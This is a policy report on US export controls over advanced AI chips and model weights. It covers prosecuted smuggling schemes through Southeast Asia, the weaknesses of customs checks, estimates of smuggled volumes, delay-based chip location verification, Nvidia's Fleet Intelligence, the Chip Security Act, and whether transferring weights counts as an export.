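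The best reply is that Beijing has seen the same argument and acted on it. AsiaOne's article on the Hong Kong stockpile cites reports from July 2026 that Chinese officials were offering companies limited numbers of H200s for training while asking them to favour Chinese chips for running models. Total approvals might stay below 200,000. China would then get American computing power for the work where its own chips are weakest and keep most of the market for its own suppliers. Huang's supporters can answer that Washington's repeated reversals encouraged this caution. That may be true, but another change of policy seems unlikely to restore Chinese buyers' confidence.

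The case against selling advanced chips to China is that they are hard to make, and a Chinese laboratory with fewer of them can train fewer models and serve fewer users. Prices suggest that the chips are scarce in China. By the end of October, one seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A server with newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Companies would not usually pay this much if domestic chips worked as well.

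The opponents also worry about military use. BIS lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the risks of advanced models. Defenders of the January policy can point out that it bans military users, requires customer screening and allows only an older generation of chips. These conditions make it harder for the Chinese army to rent the chips openly. They do much less to stop a civilian company that trains a model legitimately from later passing it to the army, because the weights can be transferred without the chips.

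A better argument for selling H200s is that China has other sources of computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. Even if we assume a TPP of 2,000 per card, the order would total 6 billion TPP, as much as about 380,000 H200s. The cards would be much less efficient than H200s for training large models, but many could run smaller ones. Blocking H200s while allowing orders on this scale would slow China's largest training runs more than its everyday use of AI.

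## How are shipments checked, and how much gets past?

Companies and officials have five chances to catch an AI server going to a forbidden buyer. The seller screens the customer, the exporter files a declaration, customs software picks out suspicious shipments, officers open some of them, and officials visit some buyers after delivery. Most of these checks start from information the buyer or exporter supplied, so a convincing lie at the beginning can get a shipment through several of them.

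### From the order to the end-use visit

The seller compares the names of the buyer, the shipping agent and the stated end user with US government lists of restricted parties. BIS also publishes warning signs, known as *red flags*, such as a customer that declines installation or gives a freight company's address as the final destination. A seller that notices a red flag should resolve it before shipping.

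Screening seems to have worked in a case involving Thailand. The Department of Justice alleges that in October 2023 three people ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company, intending to send them to China. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The Daily Signal reports that the purchase had apparently collapsed by February 2024, and that Nvidia and Supermicro, a Californian server maker, had alerted the authorities.

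Exporters shipping goods out of the United States generally have to file *Electronic Export Information* through a government system if the goods under one product code are worth more than $2,500 or need a licence. The form lists the product code, quantity, value, recipient and country of ultimate destination, and either a licence number or the reason no licence is needed. The system checks for missing or inconsistent entries and returns a confirmation number for the carrier. For air cargo, the exporter can file as late as two hours before departure.

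Until November 2026, most companies in Malaysia could receive AI servers without a US licence. An honest exporter and a smuggler who planned to send the servers on to China would therefore both have entered "Malaysia" and "no licence required".

CBP's targeting software compares declarations with cargo manifests, watch lists and past shipments. Since HS codes do not separate AI servers from other computers, the software relies on clues such as the value, the route and the companies involved. CBP keeps its criteria secret, but the software might, for example, flag a new exporter that sends $5 million of "computer parts" to a freight forwarder.

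Officers physically inspect only a small share of cargo. When they open a crate, the label on the circuit board usually identifies the accelerator, and the manufacturer can look up the buyer by serial number. A false label defeats this check unless the officer recognises the hardware.

The last check is the end-use visit after delivery. BIS's specialists for this work are *export control officers*, posted at US embassies and consulates. In mid-2025 BIS had about a dozen of them worldwide, and one covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks across all controlled goods in fiscal year 2023. Its entire budget was $191 million in 2024, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for fiscal year 2026.

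The officers need the host government's cooperation. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can restrict exports to the company the officers wanted to visit.

A visit can expose a fictitious buyer, but often too late to recover the goods. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes the alleged export of tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips from California to China. According to the complaint, a US officer in Singapore checked on one large order and could not find the named customer at its stated address or confirm that the goods had arrived in the country.

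### Malaysia's permit rule and two airport seizures

In July 2025, Malaysia added a check on US-origin AI chips in transit by requiring permits for them under its Strategic Trade Act. Customs officers can act against a shipment that lacks a required permit without having to prove that the chips are going to China.

The phrase "US origin" is ambiguous because most of these chips are made in Taiwan. Malaysian officials seem to go by who designed the chip, not where it was made, since a rule limited to chips made in the United States would cover very few.

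On 5 June 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the free-trade zone. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that the sender had declared them as "computer components" and planned to re-export them to another Asian country. Customs valued them at 52.9 million ringgit, about $12.9 million. On 15 October, officers found another 30 servers in the same zone, declared as "electronic components" and worth about 49.5 million ringgit, or $12.1 million, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026).

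The June description was close to the truth, since a server is made of computer components. Customs has a legitimate code for computer parts, so nothing on the form would have looked strange. "Electronic components" is vaguer and could describe a box of capacitors. But the October servers were worth about $400,000 each, more than twice as much as those found in June, which suggests newer chips. A sender who declares such expensive goods as ordinary components must also understate their value or risk drawing attention to the shipment.

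The sender of the June shipment had listed Malaysia as a transit destination to get around restrictions, so the documents for the first flight did not have to show the whole journey. Fortune reports that in October the customs department gave a similar explanation for the choice of Malaysia. Goods in a free-trade zone can leave again without an import entry, so officers there may get no second set of documents to compare with the first. But both seizures took place inside the zone, which shows that customs can search it and that the permit rule applies there.

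The airport's customs director linked at least five cases, together worth more than 100 million ringgit (about $25 million), to one syndicate. The June and October seizures account for almost all of that sum, so the other three were probably small. US prosecutors allege that a single scheme sent goods worth twenty times the five cases' total to China in about three weeks of 2025.

### The main prosecutions

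The routes and values in the table are allegations, except for what defendants have admitted in guilty pleas.

| Case | Route | Value | Charges | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | United States to Taiwan, then a company elsewhere in Southeast Asia, then China | $2.5 billion of servers bought, of which at least $510 million went to China in April and May 2025 | Conspiracy to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States | One defendant pleaded guilty in October 2026; the company's co-founder denies the charges |
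| EarthMade | United States to Malaysia and Singapore, then China | More than $300 million | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, conspiracy to launder money | Police arrested the owner on 1 October 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | United States to China, Hong Kong and other places | At least $160 million | Smuggling and unlawful export; related conspiracies | A Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; prosecutors charged two other men that year |
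| Singapore fraud case | Singapore to Malaysia; later destination not established | About $390 million | Fraud by false representation | Four executives charged by June 2026 |

#### Supermicro

The most serious allegations concern Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder who sat on its board. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw worked with a manager in the Taiwan office and an outside broker to have a Southeast Asian company order servers in its own name. A logistics company then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

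If this is true, the seller's screening failed because a senior executive was helping the buyer to deceive it. The compliance staff carried out an audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared for it by filling the buyer's warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers, and later set out some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Security cameras recorded the broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, and another man using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the replicas.

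An inspector could miss this by counting boxes and reading labels, but would probably catch it by switching on a random sample. The department describes the display as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say that it succeeded.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw's trial is due in March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The Taiwan manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026.

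#### EarthMade

Greg Lui owns EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he gave US manufacturers false documents about end users and destinations in 2023 and 2024. One order, for 27 servers costing about $7.6 million, went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Prokerala's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, the packing list showed that the servers contained controlled GPUs. The indictment also says that an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official in March 2024 that the servers had gone on to a buyer based in China.

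So the description of the goods was accurate, and someone in the Malaysian government apparently learned where they went. But Malaysia did not require permits for AI chips at the time. US prosecutors did not obtain an indictment until September 2026, two and a half years after the email.

Between January and October 2024, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). These payments might have raised suspicion earlier, because customers normally pay shipping companies to move goods, and a shipping company that pays for the goods itself may be hiding the real buyer.

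#### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, admitted to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

Hsu bought some of the chips inside the United States, so the seller did not have to file an export declaration. The Wire China describes a $55.6 million order to Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker with a large US business, for 300 circuit boards with a total of 2,400 GPUs. Another company had wired Hsu $1.5 million, and two days later he paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. A seller that checked only its immediate customer would have found a company in Texas.

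Prosecutors also charged Fanyue "Tom" Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. They allege that his workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN", and that the shipping papers described the GPUs as generic computer parts. An officer who opened the boxes would have seen labels that matched the papers. The authorities still detained some goods and seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash.

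#### The Singapore case

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would receive the machines. The government said the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and that it did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. By late June 2026, according to The Straits Times, prosecutors had charged a fourth executive, the chief financial officer of a local technology company.

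To prove fraud, prosecutors have to show that the men deceived the suppliers. They don't have to resolve the difficult export control question of whether Singapore required a permit for the servers, or show that the chips reached China.

### What the official record says about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based data-centre company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. No charges or court filings against it were public by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

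The main official account is a joint statement that the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued on 16 November. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after it noticed suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang, then the chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement refers to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" and contains no finding that chips went to China.

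Megaspeed has reportedly acquired more than 136,000 GPUs since 2023, for $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Republican senator Tom Cotton (2025) cited press reports that the company had near-empty offices and that US officials had found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Boxed chips could be a sign of planned smuggling or of an unfinished data centre.

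It matters whether the chips left Malaysia, because moving them to China without a licence would have been illegal, while keeping them in Malaysia and renting them to Chinese companies may have been legal before the US rule of November 2026. Megaspeed says it cooperated with inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could settle whether the chips left if investigators can check the serial numbers and inspect the machines themselves.

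Officials also disagree about how well the US government handled the case. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. That account relies mostly on unnamed officials, and the Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving chips to China (The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026)). On 19 November, House Democrats opened their own inquiry into Nvidia's influence.

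### How many chips do smugglers bring into China?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, but court cases provide a rough minimum if the allegations are true. The EarthMade order works out at about $280,000 per server, and the Lenovo order at about $23,000 per GPU. At those prices, and with eight GPUs per server, the shipments to China alleged in the three US cases would come to about 30,000 chips. If all $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers went to China, the total for 2023 to 2025 would be nearly 90,000. Servers with newer chips cost more, so the real numbers could be somewhat lower.

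The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. The Supermicro indictment covers part of the same period and alleges $510 million in shipments in about three weeks. The newspaper's minimum was probably well below the total, because otherwise that one scheme would have accounted for roughly half of the trade.

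Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made a broader estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Using public reports and other evidence, they estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on how many cases never become public.

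Sales figures are a poor guide to how much is smuggled, because they can reflect where customers are billed rather than where goods are shipped. Nvidia attributed about 18% of its revenue in its 2025 financial year to Singapore based on billing location, which some commentators took as a sign of smuggling. Nvidia said that less than 2% of its revenue came from shipments to Singapore.

### Smuggled chips beside China's other supplies

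Chinese companies also buy chips legally, rent them abroad and use chips made in China. The table converts each source into H200 equivalents by dividing its total TPP by 15,832, the TPP of one H200. The rows cover different periods, so they should not be added together.

| Supply | Number of chips | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled in 2024, median estimate | 140,000 | About 140,000, if all were H100s or H200s |
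| H20s bought legally in 2024, analysts' estimate | About 1 million | About 150,000 |
| Huawei's production in 2025, upper limit according to BIS | 200,000 | About 160,000, if all were Ascend 910Cs |
| Huawei's reported plan for 2026 | 600,000 Ascend 910Cs | About 470,000 |
| Licensed chips sold in the quarter to October 2026 | About 80,000 | About 80,000 |
| RTX Pro 5500 cards ordered in 2026 | More than 3 million | About 380,000 |

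The Huawei figures assume a TPP of about 12,500 per chip. Some analysts thought BIS's limit for 2025 was far too low. The 2026 figures are plans and orders, so actual deliveries may be smaller. The table also leaves out the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval.

There is no reliable total for chips rented abroad. Megaspeed alone reportedly bought about as many chips as the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024, though it is unclear how many of its chips served Chinese customers.

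In 2024, smuggled chips may have given China about as much arithmetic capacity as all the H20s that Chinese companies bought legally. At the low end of Grunewald and Fist's range, smuggled chips would account for about 6% of the combined capacity. If 300,000 chips were smuggled, they would account for about two-thirds. The smuggled chips were also better for training, because the H20 does arithmetic slowly. If smuggling continued at the median estimate for 2024, it would provide a much smaller share of China's supply in 2026, provided that Huawei's production and the RTX Pro orders come close to plan.

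### Have the controls reduced China's supply?

The controls reduced what Chinese companies got for their money. In 2024 they spent an estimated $12 billion on H20s, which together had the total processing performance of about 150,000 H100s. At $30,000 each, the same sum would have bought about 400,000 H100s. The loss was smaller for running models, where the H20's fast memory helps.

China also fell behind individual American buyers. The research company Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips in 2024. China got about 290,000 H200-equivalents from H20s and smuggling combined, using the median estimate for smuggling.

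The price of H200 servers in mainland China tripled over the year to October 2026, which also points to scarcity. If smugglers could easily meet the demand, competition between them would have kept the price down. But US controls are only part of the cause, since Beijing has also been holding back import approvals.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. DeepSeek succeeded with a limited supply of H800s, but that success doesn't show how much more it could have done with better chips.

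Nvidia has disputed that smuggling is a serious problem. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips, a claim that became untenable when Hsu and Sun pleaded guilty. The company has also argued that building data centres from smuggled chips makes little technical or economic sense, because it services and supports only authorised products. But Cotton's letter cites reports of a repair industry in China for illicit chips, which would hardly exist if buyers could not keep the chips running.

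After the arrests in the Thai case, Nvidia said that its screening worked well and that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us" (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). That may be true, but many buyers get Nvidia's chips from server makers and resellers. In the Supermicro and EarthMade cases, the alleged smugglers ordered complete servers from other manufacturers. Nvidia's checks would have prevented those sales only if it had also looked closely at its customers' customers. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials have pointed to gaps in the company's due diligence.

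Other sceptics doubt the controls themselves, because restrictions on Nvidia send Chinese customers to Huawei. Huawei's plans for 2026 are consistent with this, although Beijing would probably have supported a domestic supplier anyway. Separate US controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory limit how quickly Huawei can expand. A ban on AI chips therefore restricts China's total supply more while those controls hold, and less as Chinese factories learn to work without foreign equipment.

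## Can a chip's location be verified after export?

An AI chip that is switched on and connected to the internet can be roughly located, because the time it takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. Nvidia already offers software based on this idea, and Congress is considering a bill that could require such checks. But a chip that is switched off or kept offline doesn't answer, so the method is better at confirming that honest customers still have their chips than at finding smuggled ones.

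### How a delay-based check works

Delay-based location verification relies on *landmark servers*, which are trusted computers at known places. A check has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a challenge containing a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the manufacturer's record for that chip.
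4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents the owner from preparing a reply in advance.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has had time to go at most 1,000 kilometres each way:

200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and signing takes time. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

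A reply within 10 milliseconds to a server in Kuala Lumpur rules out China, because even Hainan, in the far south, is about 1,900 kilometres away. Ruling out China is harder in Hanoi, which is only about 140 kilometres from the border, because a chip there would have to answer a local server within 1.4 milliseconds. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance, so even a short delay while the chip signs its reply matters. For users near such borders, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using data about the network itself as a second check.

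A reply may be slow because the chip is far away, the network is congested or the owner has added a delay. The server should therefore repeat the test and use the fastest reply. It should also test whether the chip is near its authorised site, rather than whether it is far from China, because the latter test would be much easier to fool by delaying the reply.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that cheats could also shorten the delay by using private fibre and other fast links. This would work if the server assumes ordinary internet speeds. Signals can exceed 200 kilometres per millisecond only over radio links or hollow fibre, where they travel at nearly 300. Allowing for those links raises the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond delay to 1,500 kilometres, which is still too short to reach China from Kuala Lumpur.

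### What the method needs, and what it misses

The chip's key has to stay secret, because an owner who copied it could have a cheap computer in Malaysia respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. Advanced AI chips already contain keys for proving their identity, but they also need firmware that can answer the landmark servers and a way to refuse older firmware that can't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the H100's protection against such a rollback as probably too weak, in which case secure checks might need newer chips.

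Someone also has to run the landmark servers near the main data-centre hubs. The servers need protection because an attacker who controls one can falsify its measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough.

A successful check shows that the chip is in roughly the right area, but not who is using it or for what. Chips that a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian data centre would pass every time, so BIS needs customer records to enforce its November 2026 rule on renting. The check also can't distinguish between two data centres in the same city, so an operator could sell its chips to another operator nearby without changing the result.

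The method also does not work while chips are in transit or storage. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, the diverted chips would never have responded from their authorised site. The missing responses would have been a warning, but only if someone had a list of the chips and the date by which each should have responded.

### Registers, inspections and trackers

A serial-number register could list the chips each data centre holds. BIS's licence applications and export filings record what companies shipped, but not what each data centre holds today. Most buyers do not have to keep inventory logs for BIS, but data centres in one approval programme must keep them and report twice a year.

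A complete register would be hard to maintain because many chips pass through server makers, distributors and small resellers before reaching a data centre, and foreign companies would have to report each resale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to keep a global register on a blockchain, which would make it hard to alter old entries secretly. A reseller could still enter a false buyer when recording a sale.

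On-site inspectors can compare the register with the machines and ask who uses them. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly effective but recommend it mainly for high-risk exports because it is expensive. The alleged deception at Supermicro shows how inspections can fail. Besides the replica servers and moved labels, Avellar and Grunewald describe one defendant posing as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. They advise inspectors to verify the identity of the people they meet and test whether the equipment works. The strongest test is to switch on a chip and have it sign a challenge with its own key, which a replica can't do.

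Inspectors do not have to test every chip. If a share *p* of the chips is missing, a random sample of *n* will include at least one of them with a probability of about:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 20% of a large stock of chips is missing, a sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one missing chip. If 5% is missing, that chance falls to 40%, and the inspector needs a sample of 59 to raise it to 95%. The inspector must draw the sample from the register, because the racks hold only the chips that are still there.

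Avellar and Grunewald also propose *random return requests*. BIS would pick serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. They argue this would add little disruption, since data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. The burden would probably be greater for systems such as the GB300 rack, where removing one accelerator may mean taking out a whole tray.

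Tracking devices can locate hardware during shipping. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers. But resellers in Asia remove the trackers before sending the hardware on, according to Heise's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*. Trackers are more useful for investigating a suspected smuggler than for routine checks on every buyer.

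| Method | Can it locate chips during shipping? | How someone might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | No | Copy a chip's key or take over a landmark server |
| Serial-number register | No, it only records the planned destination | Enter a false buyer |
| On-site inspection | No | Build replicas, or bring chips back for the visit |
| Live video inspection | No | Replace the video with an AI-generated one |
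| Random return request | No | Bring the chip back before the deadline |
| Hidden tracker | Yes | Find it and remove it |

Avellar and Grunewald give delay-based checks the same "high" rating for effectiveness as on-site inspections. That seems generous for a method with so little public testing against determined cheats. Their suggestion to combine the two is more convincing, because automatic checks could cover most chips and inspectors could visit the sites with missing or suspicious replies.

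### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software, later named Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. A company official told Reuters, in a story carried by The American Bazaar, that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The official compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based services, which usually identify the right country but often get the city wrong.

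Nvidia planned to offer the location feature first on Blackwell chips, which include the B300. Evertiq (2025) reported that Nvidia was considering support for older generations, such as the one with the H100 and H200. Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful but rudimentary prototype on H100s, without giving an accuracy figure.

The rate of false alarms matters as much as precision. If 1% of chips at their declared locations failed a check, one round covering 100,000 such GPUs would produce 1,000 false alarms, about two-thirds the number of end-use checks BIS completed in fiscal year 2023. Repeating the check would clear many of them, but not those caused by a permanently slow connection.

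On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require *neoclouds*, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool if they are outside the United States. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Bloomberg described the wider compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

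Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone has reportedly acquired. As announced, the requirement applies only to neoclouds, so a front company could try to avoid it by claiming to buy servers for its own use. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

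### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate version, sponsored by Tom Cotton, would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Exporters would also have had to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with.

Later versions are more flexible. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allows several kinds of security mechanism:

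- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company that it still controls and operates the chips
- delay-based checks with a landmark server
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Secretary approves

Microsoft, for example, might be able to certify the chips in its own foreign data centres without new firmware. A server maker that had sold its machines could not do this, because it would no longer control them.

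The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The bill's main provision, quoted in Rehman's blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves the Secretary a lot of discretion.

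Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a company could prepare for them. This is a weakness in the text, although the Secretary could still demand surprise visits. Rehman also considers the one-year deadline too long. A year would allow many more shipments without checks, but the Secretary could act sooner.

Supporters have tried to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. In July 2026, Senator Banks's office reported that a planned amendment to the Senate's version would include the Act and two other bills aimed at China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment (Senator Banks's office, 2026, *Tech*). Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

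Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Members of his committee want them in the final defence bill. The Act was not yet law then.

### Would it work, and would customers accept it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and notes that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Fleet Intelligence is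 better evidence than a recalled conversation, and it shows that Nvidia can run basic location checks on many chips. How well those checks would work against a skilled smuggler is still untested.

Cost is a weaker objection. Avellar and Grunewald put firmware development at under $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the same 2024 study for a lower total, under $1 million over several years. The highest figure, $12.5 million, would buy only about 420 H200s at $30,000 each. Audits and staff time would add to these costs, especially for small data centres.

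Customers may worry more about what else the software could do. In July 2025, China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about "serious security issues" in its chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that US experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown functions. Nvidia denied putting *backdoors*, or hidden means of access, in its chips. It later said of its monitoring software, "There is no kill switch" (Vietnam Star, reposting CNBC).

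A location check needs only a signed reply and a timer, not access to a customer's data or the power to turn off a chip. Software experts have said that Nvidia could add location checks without weakening security, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. But Beijing's concern has some basis, because a firmware update that added location checks could in principle also make chips restrict their own operation in places under export controls, a design that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses. Customers already take this risk with every firmware update from Nvidia. Letting outside experts inspect the code would reduce the risk, though a government that distrusts the United States might still refuse the chips.

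The industry association also fears that the Act would reduce American companies' foreign sales, while supporters expect it to increase them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a US advocacy group, argues that without location checks BIS must either restrict exports broadly or approve more of them and accept more smuggling. Three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders in June 2026 that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales. They develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet summarising an NBC report.

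The US rule of November 2026 strengthens the supporters' argument somewhat, because honest Malaysian companies now face the same licence requirement as smugglers. Reliable location checks would give BIS a reason to treat them differently, but the sales would follow only if BIS then made licences easier to get.

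## When does US law treat a model, or access to one, as an export?

A company can transfer a model's weights, which lets the recipient run the model independently, or it can keep the weights and answer requests over the internet, as companies with closed models mostly do for a fee. US export rules fit a transfer of weights fairly well, though no entry on the control list currently names weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also applied the rules to answers, on a much weaker legal basis.

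### Are weights technology, software or neither?

The EAR cover goods, software and technology. BIS specifies that information outside the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR. If weights were neither software nor technology, their owner would not need a licence under these rules to send them to any country or recipient, including a foreign army.

The EAR define *technology* as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and give "models" as an example. But the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces that word back to at least 1996, so the drafters were not thinking of large language models. A better argument for treating weights as technology is that nobody can use a language model without them. This argument may be too broad, though, because it would also make a song technology for a music player.

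Lawyers who have written about the question still tend to treat weights as technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the "cleanest fit" for export control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. BIS took the same view in January 2025, when it put weights in an entry with the letter E, which denotes technology.

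Sending model weights abroad is an export whether they count as technology or software. An American company that copies unencrypted weights to a server in Frankfurt has exported them, even if only its own staff can log in.

The label matters more for foreign employees, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code. Weights resemble object code in that machines run them and people can't read them. But if they are technology, giving a copy to a foreign engineer in San Francisco is an export to the country where she most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. For an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen, that country is Canada.

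Working near a model's weights is not enough to count as an export. Inspection is a release only if it reveals the technology, and seeing a few thousand of a trillion numbers reveals almost nothing. Knowingly giving someone a password that opens the whole file is different, because the EAR treat the password like a decryption key.

### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

An export needs a licence only if some rule requires one. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created such a requirement, under ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models because BIS judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since buyers could download that one instead.

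The licence requirement applied worldwide. Companies from the United States and its closest partners could use an exception if they met security conditions for their computer systems, buildings and staff. BIS reviewed most licence applications under a presumption of denial. A Japanese company that met the conditions could have hosted an American developer's weights in Osaka without a licence, while an Indian company would have needed one, which BIS would probably have refused.

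4E091 could also apply to weights that a foreign company had trained on controlled chips, wherever it wanted to send them. Weights stayed under the entry even after fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model) or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory). Otherwise, a company could have adjusted a few weights and presented the result as a new, uncontrolled model.

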